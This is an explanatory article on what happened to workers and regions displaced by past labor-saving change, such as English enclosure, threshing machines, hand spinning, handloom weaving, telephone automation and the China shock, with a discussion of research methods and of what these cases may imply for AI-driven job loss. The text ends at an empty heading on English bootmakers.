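# What happened to workers and regions displaced by past labor-saving change, and what it implies for AI

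## What displacement is and which transitions are compared

Labor-saving change is a change in technology, organization or property rights that lets fewer workers produce the same output. It has put people out of work many times over the past few centuries. Landowners fenced off English common fields, spinning and weaving moved from cottages to mills, machines replaced hand labor on farms in England and later in the American South, and telephone companies replaced operators with automatic switches. Economists and historians have used parish registers, censuses, payroll files, death records and election returns to trace what happened to the people and places affected. Interest in their findings has grown as artificial intelligence (AI) takes on tasks that employers used to pay people to do.

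Displacement means losing a job or livelihood because demand for the work has gone, not because of the worker's conduct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it slightly differently. Its *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work for them, or because their position or shift was abolished. By that count, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025. About 3.3 million of them had been with their employer for at least three years, and 66.1 percent of this group had work again in January 2026. The bureau's definition includes layoffs during a slump, after which the same job may come back. It excludes the self-employed, so a cottager who lost the right to graze a cow on common land would not be counted.

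Some displaced workers suffer scarring, a loss of earnings or health that persists long after they find another job. In the worst cases the harm can be fatal, and researchers use the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcohol-related disease.

### Workers and places

Incumbents are already working in a trade or place when the change arrives. Entrants start work afterwards, and most of them are young people or newcomers. An incumbent may lose a wage that no other local employer will match, while an entrant loses only one option and can train for something else. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) found that young women who came of age after their city's telephone exchange went automatic were as likely to have jobs as before, but existing operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paying occupations or out of the workforce.

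For the same reason, what happens to workers and what happens to places are separate questions. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults and 7,000 jobs, 1,000 of them in a furniture factory that closes. Ten years later, clinics, schools and restaurants have added 1,100 jobs, so the town has 7,100 jobs and has recovered by that measure. But the furniture workers may have gained nothing if the new jobs went to people who were at school when the factory closed or who lived somewhere else. And if the adult population has grown to 11,000, the share of adults at work has fallen from 70 percent to under 65, so the town has not recovered by that other common measure. Conversely, displaced workers may move away and do well while the town shrinks.

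American data show a split much like the one in the invented town. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the areas that faced the most Chinese competition more than regained their lost jobs after 2010, but the people who had held the factory jobs did not recover on average.

Policies also differ in whether they target workers or regions. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US program that began in 1962 and lapsed in 2022, helped workers who lost jobs to imports. Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Place-based policy instead directs aid at a region and its employers. Some employers avoid layoffs by natural attrition, letting the workforce shrink through retirement, voluntary exit and reduced hiring. This protects current workers but leaves fewer openings for new entrants.

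### The episodes

The table lists the main transitions in rough chronological order. Most had no clear beginning or end, so many of the dates are approximate.

| Episode | Main dates | Cause of the lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary enclosure in England | 1604–1914, mostly after 1750 | Property right |
| Hand spinning and hand weaving in Britain | About 1770–1850 | Machine |
| Threshing machines in England | About 1790–1850 | Machine |
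| Farm machinery in the US South | About 1930–1970 | Machine, alongside federal farm policy |
| Telephone switching in the US | From the late 1910s, over half the network by 1940 | Machine |
| Coal closures | US from 1980; Britain mainly in the 1980s and 1990s | Mixed: fuel prices and machines, and in Britain government policy |
| Factory closures in rich countries | From the 1970s | Mixed: trade and machines |
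| China shock | 1992 to about 2010 | Trade, following policy reform in China |

Enclosure consolidated the scattered strips that medieval villagers farmed in large open fields into separate holdings, each with a single owner or tenant. Early enclosures required unanimous local agreement. The US National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* reports that around 1700 Parliament began to let the owners of three-quarters of an area's land, by value, petition for an act enclosing all its common property, even if other residents objected. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* puts the eventual total at more than 5,200 bills covering about 6.8 million acres, just over a fifth of England. Historians still disagree about how far this drove farm laborers off the land for good, so enclosure counts as a labor-saving change only on one reading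 of the evidence, though it plainly changed who could make a living from the land.

The China shock is the surge of Chinese imports into rich countries from the 1990s to about 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates its start to 1992, when China's leader Deng Xiaoping extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment. China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 0.7 percent in 1991 to 2.0 percent in 2000, then jumped to 7.9 percent by 2007.

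Enclosure and import competition are informative analogies to automation rather than cases of it. When a machine replaces a worker, production usually stays in the country, and the savings go to local owners, customers or remaining staff. Import competition moves production abroad, domestic suppliers also lose orders, and the gain comes back mainly as cheaper goods. Enclosure transferred claims on land from some people to others and required no machines. As with automation, the people displaced in these episodes lost a living and had to find another. Autor and colleagues write that job loss is "presumably" equally scarring whether imports, technology or regulation caused it. That assumption is reasonable, but much of the case for learning about AI from trade depends on it.

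The dates in the table don't show how suddenly a change could arrive, either. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T began automating its telephone exchanges in the late 1910s, using technology from the 1880s, and took decades to finish. Yet a small or medium-sized city typically switched to dial service all at once, so the change was abrupt for the operators there.

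### Three research designs

A town that loses a factory may have been declining anyway. Most modern studies of displacement use one or more of three methods to account for this.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in affected places or people with the change in similar unaffected ones. Suppose two towns each have 1,000 women at work, and only the first automates its telephone exchange. Five years later, the first town has 900 women at work and the second has 960. The first town's fall of 100 overstates the effect of automation, because the second town lost 40 without it. The estimated effect is the difference, a loss of 60 jobs.

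This comparison only works if the first town would also have lost 40 had it kept its operators. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. They found that before the switch, employment, marriage, fertility and school enrollment had followed similar trends in the switching cities and in cities of similar size that didn't switch. This makes it more plausible that the trends would have stayed similar without the switch, though something else could still have affected the switching cities at the same time.

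An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts how hard a place is hit but should affect the outcome in no other way. It helps when the outcome may have caused the change being studied. For example, farmers may buy harvesters because laborers have already left. Suppose a harvester maker sells mainly near its repair depots, so that 60 percent of farms near a depot buy a harvester and 20 percent of those farther away do. Farm employment falls by 8 percent in the near counties and 4 percent in the far ones. The extra 40 points of adoption go with 4 points of extra job loss, which implies that moving from no harvesters to one on every farm would cut employment by about 10 percent (4 divided by 0.4). This reasoning fails if the depots stand beside a new railway that carried laborers off to the city, because the railway would also have lowered employment near the depots.

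Studies of the China shock face a similar problem. American imports of Chinese furniture can rise because Chinese factories improve, or because a housing boom makes Americans want more furniture from everywhere, including North Carolina. Autor, Dorn and their co-authors therefore use Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, among them Australia, Germany and Japan, to predict the growth in American imports. A surge that appears in all these markets is more likely to have begun in China. However, this method does not filter out changes in demand common to all rich countries. Researchers have tested for this kind of problem by checking whether later shocks are correlated with earlier outcomes, and the large majority of those tests showed no sign of it.

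Exposure measures how hard a region or group is hit. In its usual form it is the region's earlier share of jobs in each affected industry, multiplied by the size of the shock to that industry and added up:

exposure of region *i* = sum over industries *j* of (share of *i*'s jobs in *j*) × (shock to *j*)

Consider a hypothetical region, Ironvale, with 30 percent of its jobs in steel, and another, Portside, with 5 percent. If steel loses a fifth of its workers nationally, Ironvale's exposure is 30 × 0.2, or 6 jobs in every hundred, and Portside's is 5 × 0.2, or 1 in every hundred. These figures are predictions based on each region's earlier mix of jobs, so they would be the same whether Ironvale's own mills closed or survived. The measure is designed this way because local closures may reflect local mismanagement.

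In American studies the region is normally a commuting zone, a cluster of counties within which most people live and work. For the China shock, an industry's exposure is the growth in Chinese imports of its product relative to the size of the American market for that product. The 2025 study also holds constant each zone's overall share of manufacturing jobs, so it in effect compares a zone that made furniture with one that made something China did not export. Exposure can be very uneven across zones, as with coal mining, which employed people in only 258 commuting zones in 1980, a little over a third of the total.

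### The limit of regional comparisons

Suppose total employment then falls by 8 percent in Ironvale and by 3 percent in Portside. Ironvale had 5 points more exposure and its employment fell by 5 points more, so each point of exposure goes with one extra point of job loss. This is a sound estimate of the difference between the regions, but not of how many jobs the country lost because steel declined. That number depends on what would have happened to both regions if steel had not declined. The table gives three possibilities, assuming the regions are equal in size.

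| Change in both regions had steel held up | Effect of steel's decline on Ironvale | Effect on Portside | Effect on both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8 points | −3 points | −5.5 points |
| −2% | −6 points | −1 point | −3.5 points |
| −6% | −2 points | +3 points | +0.5 points |

The gap is 5 points in every row, so the data can't show which row is correct. In the last row, there was a recession, and steel's decline helped Portside, perhaps because former steelworkers or investment moved there, or because cheaper steel helped its other industries. Multiplying the regional result by average exposure gives a national loss of 3.5 points, which is right only in the middle row, where a region with no steel industry would have been unaffected.

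Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* express it as *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cX*, where *y* is a region's outcome, *x* is the region's own shock and *X* is the national average shock. The national effect of the shock is *b* + *c*. A comparison of regions recovers only *b*, because *X* is the same for every region and drops out when one region is subtracted from another. The missing *c* contains everything that reaches all regions together, such as a cut in interest rates, and the average spillover between regions. Comparisons of workers have the same problem when the shock also affects the comparison group.

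Regional comparisons leave out effects large enough to turn an estimated job loss into a gain. The best-known estimate for the China shock, about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007, comes from scaling up a regional comparison and was presented as a benchmark. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht 2025) compares it with two models of the whole economy. In one, shrinking manufacturing centers drag down their neighbors, and 2.2 million jobs are lost. The other allows for changes in how many people nationwide want to work, and employment rises by about 1.5 million. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about links between regions and people's willingness to work, and regional data alone cannot be used to determine which assumptions are right.

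How many places lost depends on the same unknown, the gain from trade with China that was common to all regions. Autor, Dorn and Hanson added different values for this gain to their regional estimates of lost income. With a gain of 0.22 percent, the figure from standard trade models, commuting zones holding 32.8 percent of the population were worse off. Doubling the gain cut that share to 15.9 percent. With a gain of 1.25 percent, based on a high estimate of how far Chinese goods lowered consumer prices, it was 6.3 percent. A country can therefore gain on average while many of its regions lose, but the number that lose cannot be calculated from the gaps between regions alone.

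The difficulty may be greater for AI. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, acknowledges that job losses from AI may be less geographically concentrated than those from trade. Regional comparisons need some places that the shock largely spared, and they partly capture people and business moving to those places from the ones that were hit. If a shock arrived everywhere at once, researchers would have little to compare, and displaced workers would have fewer places to go.

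## Parish records of enclosure and threshing machines in England

Economists can compare thousands of rural English parishes, much as they compare commuting zones in modern America. A parish had 387 people on average in 1831 and usually covered a single village. One parish might enclose its common land decades before its neighbor, or acquire a threshing machine while the next still threshed by hand. Economists can trace both changes parish by parish through Acts of Parliament, tithe surveys, censuses and newspaper advertisements.

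### From petition to award

In the mid-18th century many parishes still had open fields, along with common pasture, marsh and woodland. Villagers grazed animals on the stubble after harvest. Some could also use the commons to keep a cow, cut turf and gorse for fuel, or dig clay and stone for building.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe how landowners used Parliament to end this system. Those who wanted enclosure negotiated with their neighbors, hired a lawyer to draft a bill and held a public meeting. They then had to post the petition on the church door for three summer Sundays. With the bill, they sent Parliament a list of every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. By custom, the owners of three-quarters of the land by value had to consent,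 though some accounts put the threshold at four-fifths. No law set a figure until 1836, when Parliament chose two-thirds. A squire with 80 percent of the land could therefore outvote forty smallholders, and villagers who owned no land had no say.

A committee of members of Parliament (MPs), mostly from the same county or a neighboring one, checked the bill against a long set of procedural rules and heard objections. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed. When one became law, a surveyor and usually three commissioners went to the parish. They mapped the land, held meetings where people could claim their rights, and questioned residents about who used the commons and for what. Anyone who disagreed with their decisions could appeal to the courts. The commissioners then issued the award, which set out the new holdings and abolished common rights. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners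 first met in 1782 and issued the award just over three years later, in 1785.

Landowners shared the costs of enclosure in proportion to their holdings. Lawyers, surveyors, fences and new roads cost at least £12 an acre on average, so a farmer with 20 acres could owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Small farmers had to pay at the time of enclosure, before they had seen any benefit, and they could rarely borrow.

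### Who went without compensation

Commissioners compensated legal rights but generally ignored customary use. An earlier version of Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer's paper (2022) collects village studies that show the consequences. People whose rights were attached to an open-field holding or a particular cottage usually received a plot of land, while those who had cut turf or furze only by custom typically got nothing when the practice ended. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, the commissioners rejected between 12 and 15 percent of claims on the commons.

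Gleaning, the gathering of leftover grain after harvest, had even weaker legal standing. The Court of Common Pleas ruled in 1788 that the poor had no general right to glean, so commissioners had nothing to compensate. Many farmers still allowed it, but a family could lose the grain whenever the farmer changed his mind.

Compensation could also be too small to use. In Burton Latimer, Northamptonshire, house-dwellers and cottagers with common rights received about 73 acres in exchange for 800 acres of common. Arthur Young, a farming writer who championed enclosure, quoted a commissioner who admitted that people whose plots were too small to keep a cow sold both cow and land to richer farmers. But tithe owners, who had a claim on a tenth of the parish's produce, typically received about a fifth of the open-field land, and the other landowners had to pay for fencing it.

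Many smallholders sold their land. In Croston, Lancashire, the number of farmers with less than five acres fell from 68 to 40. The historian Jeanette Neeson found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open. This simple difference-in-differences comparison makes a general decline of small farming a less likely explanation.

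### How much laborers had to lose

Besides smallholders with a legal claim, villages included laborers who lived mainly on wages. Historians disagree about how much these laborers lost through enclosure. The economic historian Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that common rights could provide a large part of a poor family's living. She estimated that a cow could bring in as much as half a laborer's wage. Women and children did much of the grazing, dairying and fuel collecting, and had few other ways to earn. Neeson likewise argued that the commons gave many villagers some independence from employers.

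In *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002), the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor checked how many laborers kept a cow on the common in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. Most laborers there had no common rights before enclosure, so losing such rights cannot have made them dependent on wages.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the typical Midland laborer was a small dairy farmer before parliamentary enclosure. But ten settlements in one region are too few to generalize to all of England. Historians have found wider access elsewhere, including in Yorkshire townships where every established household could use the waste (rough, uncultivated land). Families with no legal right to graze a cow may also still have gathered fuel. The two sides are partly describing different people. Enclosure probably did the most damage to cottagers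 and very small owners, some of whom then became laborers, while people who already lived on wages lost smaller and less well-documented benefits.

### Yields and landownership

To measure the effects more widely, Heldring and his co-authors linked 5,383 enclosure acts to England's roughly 15,000 parishes. Their wheat figures come from tithe surveys of about 1836. Relying on these surveys narrows the sample to about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 were enclosed by act between 1750 and 1830.

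Comparing parishes with and without an enclosure act would mislead, because many of those without one had already enclosed much of their land by private agreement. They had less to gain from Parliament and may already have been farming better. Heldring and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable based on the committee stage. For each parish, they calculate the share of enclosure petitions that passed among the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish itself. Neighboring parishes would have faced similar committees, and MPs had wide discretion over how strictly to apply the rules. A parish in an area with lenient committees was more likely to end up enclosed, for reasons that should have little to do with its own farming. The local pass rate was not significantly related to a parish's taxable wealth or population in 1525, or to how well its land suited wheat.

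The team had used a different instrument in its first draft, *The economic effects of the English Parliamentary enclosures* (2021). It followed individual MPs through their careers and measured how often enclosure bills passed in the constituencies they represented. The results changed considerably between versions.

| Effect of parliamentary enclosure | 2021 draft | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat yield | About 5 bushels an acre more, a quarter of the average | 45 percent higher |
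| Inequality in land value (Gini coefficient) | Up by about 0.1 | Up by 0.22, against an average of 0.74 |
| Population density | Lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation | Not in the main results |
| Men over 20 in farming, as a share of the whole population | Down about 9 points, against an average of 16 percent | Not in the main results |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone's land is worth the same, to 1, when one person has it all. In both versions, enclosure raised yields and concentrated land in fewer hands, but the size of each effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 45 percent yield gain runs from roughly 8 to 82 percent. That estimate also applies only to parishes whose decision on whether to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. For the average parish, including those with little left to enclose, Heldring and his co-authors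 estimate effects about three-quarters smaller, which implies a yield gain of around 11 percent and a rise in the Gini of about 0.05.

The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't use the instrument. They compared rents on charity-owned plots before and after enclosure and found a rise of about 25 percent. Using land's share of national income, they converted this into a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. The tithe surveys lack yields for many enclosed parishes, especially in the Midlands, because enclosure acts often abolished tithes and surveyors then had no reason to record them. The results held up when the researchers dropped the counties with the most missing parishes.

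### Whether people left the land

The first section left open whether enclosure saved labor. The 2021 draft offered the most direct evidence that it did, since it found fewer people per acre and a smaller share of the population in farm work. In its simpler comparisons, which did not use the instrument, density fell more where farmers had enclosed the fields long before and only the commons remained to divide. This would make sense if poor families had relied on the commons and moved away when they lost them.

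The 2022 and 2024 versions leave population density out of their main results without explaining why. The new instrument may not have produced the same finding, or the team may have decided that migration records were a better test. Until someone reports the estimate with the newer method, the earlier finding is weak support for the claim that enclosure emptied villages. Even if the newer method confirmed it, it would not prove that claim, because England's population more than doubled between 1750 and 1830. An enclosed parish could have ended up with a lower density than an unenclosed one by growing more slowly.

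Karl Marx made the best-known case that enclosure drove people out, arguing that it robbed villagers of their land and "set free" a workforce for industry. The historian J. D. Chambers replied in 1953 that population records did not fit this account. Villages generally kept growing after enclosure, and planting hedges, digging ditches and farming more intensively all required labor. He thought the factories drew workers from a rising population, including the surplus from villages that had never enclosed. Later findings fell between these two views. Nicholas Crafts reported a small link between enclosure and out-migration at county level in 1978, while Robert Allen concluded in 1992 that people from the south Midlands did not go to the northern factories.

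Heldring and colleagues tested Marx's argument with the 1851 census, which recorded where people were born and where they lived. They looked for parishes that sent an unusually large share of their migrants to Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, the center of industry. About 5 percent of parishes did, and parliamentary enclosure raised a parish's chance of doing so by 3 percentage points. But migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely to work in manufacturing. People mostly moved short distances, and parliamentary enclosure happened to be common in the Midlands and the north, near the new industrial towns.

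The 2024 version concludes that enclosure pushed people off the land, but its main migration measures show where migrants went rather than how many left. A parish could send most of its migrants to Lancashire and still lose very few people. Marx was right that enclosure was connected to migration to the industrial north, but the census does not establish that enclosure created the factory workforce.

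These parish comparisons offer no direct evidence of how many people died because of enclosure. Heldring and his co-authors did not estimate its effect on mortality in any of the three versions, and a fall in population density could reflect deaths, fewer births or people moving away. Parish burial registers could help, but they would miss anyone who left for a town and died there.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

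The threshing machine is a much clearer case of displacement. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and laborers did it by hand with flails through the winter, when farms had little other work. It supplied up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. A machine driven by horses raised output per worker about fivefold, and one driven by water about tenfold. Horses, women and boys could run the machines, so the men with flails were not replaced by skilled operators.

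Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, but it spread slowly until it became cheaper and more reliable after 1810. In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread to 45 counties. Crowds burned barns and hayricks, confronted officials and attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The rioters were farm workers and village craftsmen, unlike the Luddites, who had broken textile machinery two decades earlier. The army put the rising down, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which were not carried out.

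In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how far threshing machines were responsible for the unrest of 1830–32. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to mid-1830 for "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines from contemporary farm surveys and compared the locations with those of more than 3,000 incidents of unrest. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

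That gap might understate the effect, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for the number of machines. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay should have had fewer machines. After adjusting for population and other differences, they found that a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine.

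That figure is so high that it is hard to believe for a single machine, and the incomplete records probably explain much of it. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but the advertisements had shown a machine in only 36 of these, or 11 percent. If the advertisements recorded one machine in nine across all parishes, each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, and the effect per real machine is closer to 0.7 riots. That would still be a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

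The soil comparison is otherwise well supported. Before 1830, parishes with light soil had no more arson or machine-breaking than those with heavy soil, and the two groups did not differ noticeably in population density, the share of people in farming or spending on the poor. The comparison would still be misleading if wheat-growing parishes had some other new grievance in 1830, such as a harvest that was worse for wheat than for other crops. But unemployment also suggests that the machines were the cause. In 1834, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, with no such difference in summer.

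Threshing machines seem to have provoked less unrest where other jobs were nearby. When Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centers, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half. A thresher who lost his winter work near one of these centers could look for a job in town, while one in rural Wiltshire had fewer alternatives.

By contrast, the link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more land before 1820. Caprettini and Voth argue that a laborer with a cow or some sheep on the common could get through a winter without threshing, while one without them had nothing to fall back on. But most laborers in the villages Shaw-Taylor studied had no common rights to lose, which is a problem for this explanation. Heavily enclosed areas may also have had larger farms that hired more wage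 laborers, which could help explain the stronger link. Both comparisons are simple correlations because the soil instrument is too weak in half the sample, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

### Poor relief as a cushion

Laborers who lost their winter work could turn to the parish for relief. Under the Old Poor Law, which dates from around 1600, each parish taxed the occupiers of local property to support its own poor. Overseers gave out money, food or work. From the 1790s many parishes in the south also topped up wages according to the price of bread and the family's size. In the 1,251 parishes for which Caprettini and Voth have figures, relief in 1803 averaged about 14 shillings per inhabitant and ranged from a few pence to £5.

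The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun argued in 2013 that this spending reduced social unrest. They compared English counties and found less unrest where poor relief was more generous. They also argued that relief helped new technology spread, because people with some protection against harm from it had less reason to resist it. Their evidence is a correlation between counties, and those that spent more may have differed in other ways. Relief did not prevent the Swing riots, which were most intense in the south and east, where spending was high. This does not refute their argument, because parishes spent most where laborers were poorest, and nobody knows how many riots there would have been without relief. Caprettini and Voth had too little data to test whether discontent with the Poor Law itself contributed to the riots.

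Critics at the time thought poor relief made matters worse. A royal commission argued in 1834 that farmers could pay less because the parish topped up wages, and Parliament then restricted relief for able-bodied people outside workhouses. The economic historian George Boyer later argued, with less moralizing, that farmers who dominated parish government laid workers off in winter and used relief to keep them nearby for the harvest. Other taxpayers, including some who hired no labor, shared the cost.

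The same arrangement could make a threshing machine look cheaper than it was. Suppose a farmer pays 40 percent of a parish's poor tax, and a machine saves him £10 in winter wages. If the parish gives the out-of-work thresher £5, the farmer pays only £2 of it and his neighbors pay the other £3.

Relief also tied people to one place. A laborer normally had a claim only on the parish where he had legal settlement, which he acquired by birth, marriage, apprenticeship or certain kinds of employment. If he went to Manchester and found no work, the authorities there could send him back. For that reason, some laborers must have stayed in villages where winter work had disappeared. The riots were milder where laborers could more easily leave for other jobs.

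## Wage series and linked censuses of workers whose trades disappeared

By the time machines took over threshing, which was men's winter work, many women in the same villages had already lost their own winter work, spinning. In the mid-18th century, women all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home, fitting it around the harvest and other farm jobs. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women and children. Probably only farming employed more.

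### Hand spinning

From about 1770, mill owners replaced spinning wheels with machines driven by water and later by steam. Cotton spinners lost their work first because cotton was the easiest fiber to spin by machine. Wool and flax spinners followed. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Crowds broke some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers.

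Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources on women's work, including three large surveys. Around 1770, the farming writer Arthur Young found spinning in more than half of the places he had information about, and work for women was easy to find. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered questions from the royal commission on the Poor Law in 1834, 14 percent had no work for women and 34 percent had little or only irregular work. Nineteen percent, including some of the same parishes, called the work seasonal.

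Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. More than 40 percent of them had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in the 1830s. Half had little or irregular work for women in the 1830s, compared with only one place around 1770. Factories did not replace the lost work. In 1851, less than 1 percent of the population held jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

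By 1834 farming had also been through a long slump, and the parish officials who answered the commission had to explain why poor relief cost so much. Spinning disappeared everywhere, so there are no unaffected parishes to compare with. But officials in some parishes brought up the loss of spinning unprompted. Hundreds of parishes reported little or no work for women, which is hard to reconcile with some scholars' argument that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure.

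Spinners' pay is less well documented than their numbers. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that their wages had jumped by the end of the 17th century, which made it worth inventing machines to replace them. But Humphries and Schneider reconstructed wages from piece rates and the amount a woman could spin in a day, and found that pay was low and rose little before the machines arrived.

### Handloom weavers and the Luddites

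Spinning machines at first created work for weavers, who were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. Handloom weavers worked at home for a manufacturer who supplied the yarn and paid them by the piece. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that their number peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810–20. For about 20 years from the late 1790s, they earned more than building laborers.

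Allen calculates a good weaver's earnings from the price of cloth:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

A good weaver could make just over two 29-yard pieces of standard printing cloth a week. Suppose a piece sells for 20 shillings, the yarn costs 12 and the manufacturer takes 3, leaving the weaver 5. If competition from power looms lowers the price to 18 shillings and the other costs stay the same, the weaver gets 3, so a 10 percent fall in the price of cloth cuts his income by 40 percent.

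William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. Its shuttle crossed the cloth 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. But a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who operated it earned less than handloom weavers. Engineers raised the speed to about 76 crossings a minute after 1822, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

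The Luddite protests came before most of this, in 1811–13, when power looms were still rare. Mind Matters (2019), quoting *Smithsonian* magazine, describes troops breaking up a crowd demanding more work and better wages in Nottingham on March 11, 1811. The war against Napoleon had damaged trade, and food was expensive. Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters mostly attacked a type of machine their trade had used for generations, in protest at low pay and shoddy goods. Many Luddites were therefore protesting a wartime slump rather than a machine that had already replaced them. In Yorkshire, however, workers who finished woolen cloth attacked machines that did threaten their jobs, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with power looms. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

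Handloom weavers' pay collapsed years before their jobs disappeared. According to evidence given to Parliament in 1834, weavers around Bolton earned nearly 27 shillings a week in about 1800 and just over 6 in about 1830. Food had become cheaper, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference. The statistician George Wood estimated in 1910 that the number of handloom weavers in cotton was still about 240,000 in 1830, then fell to about 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

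Allen blames the power loom for the collapse. Duncan Bythell, in his 1969 history of the weavers, put more weight on overcrowding. Plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom was cheap, so newcomers kept arriving even as pay fell. The timing supports Bythell for the first few years after 1815, when Britain had only a few thousand power looms. By the 1830s it had around 100,000, so competition from the mills is the more likely cause for that period.

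Historians give several reasons why weavers stayed in the trade. Power-loom mills mainly hired women and teenagers, so a middle-aged man had little chance of a job there, and many weavers lived far from the nearest mill. At home, a weaver's wife and children could wind yarn or work a second loom. Weavers also disliked factory hours and discipline. Some could still get orders for fine or patterned cloth, which power looms could not yet make well. In many families the children went to the mill while their father kept weaving.

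Witnesses at parliamentary inquiries in the 1830s described weavers' families living on oatmeal and potatoes, with little bedding or clothing. Many of them may have chosen the worst cases because they were campaigning for a minimum wage, which Parliament refused. The wage series leaves little doubt that weavers were poor, but neither it nor the testimony shows how many became ill or died early because of the decline.

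### The long stagnation of British wages

The weavers' decline came at a time when pay grew slowly across Britain. Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by 12 percent. Wages caught up after 1840. He called the earlier period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial Manchester in the 1840s.

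Other economic historians disagree about how long the stagnation lasted. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 that working-class living standards had improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Much of the gap comes from how they measured the cost of living, including the weight they gave to rent and particular foods. They agree that workers gained little before about 1820.

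They also disagree about the cause. Allen argues that the new technology required heavy investment, so more of the country's income went to profits until there was enough capital. Others point to war, bad harvests, tariffs on imported grain and a population that doubled in about 60 years. A third explanation is that machines replaced workers faster than new jobs appeared.

Weavers alone cannot explain the stagnation. They made up about 4 percent of a workforce of about 6 million around 1820. If they had all started on average pay and lost two-thirds of it, average pay across the workforce would have fallen by less than 3 percent. Spinners were a much larger group, but most wage series cover men, so a family could lose a wife's spinning income without the figures changing.

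### Linking one person across censuses

A wage series shows what a job paid, but not what happened to the people who left it. To find out, researchers look for the same person in two censuses, usually ten years apart, by matching name, birthplace and an age about ten years greater. People with common names, such as John Smith, are hard to identify because many others share them. Matching is easier in British censuses because they record the place of birth in detail, while American ones give only the state or country.

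Linked census samples omit people who died or emigrated between censuses, including men who lost their trades and sailed for America. False matches between different people's records can also look like job changes.

Women are the largest group that standard methods miss, because most changed their surname when they married. Most linking studies of the early 20th century therefore follow only men. Researchers could include women who stayed single or were already married, but losing a job may have affected whether a woman married.

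Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link telephone operators across censuses, even if the women had changed their names at marriage. On FamilySearch, a public genealogy website, users attach census records to pages for their relatives, and often know a woman's married name. Feigenbaum and Gross started with 96,183 operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census. They found a little over a third of these women on the site, and about half of those also had a link to the next census, which left 27,473 women, or about one in six. Women who never had children are probably underrepresented, because most people build trees for their own ancestors. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hardest to link, and found that an operator's chance of being in the sample did not depend on whether her city had automated.

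### English bootmakers

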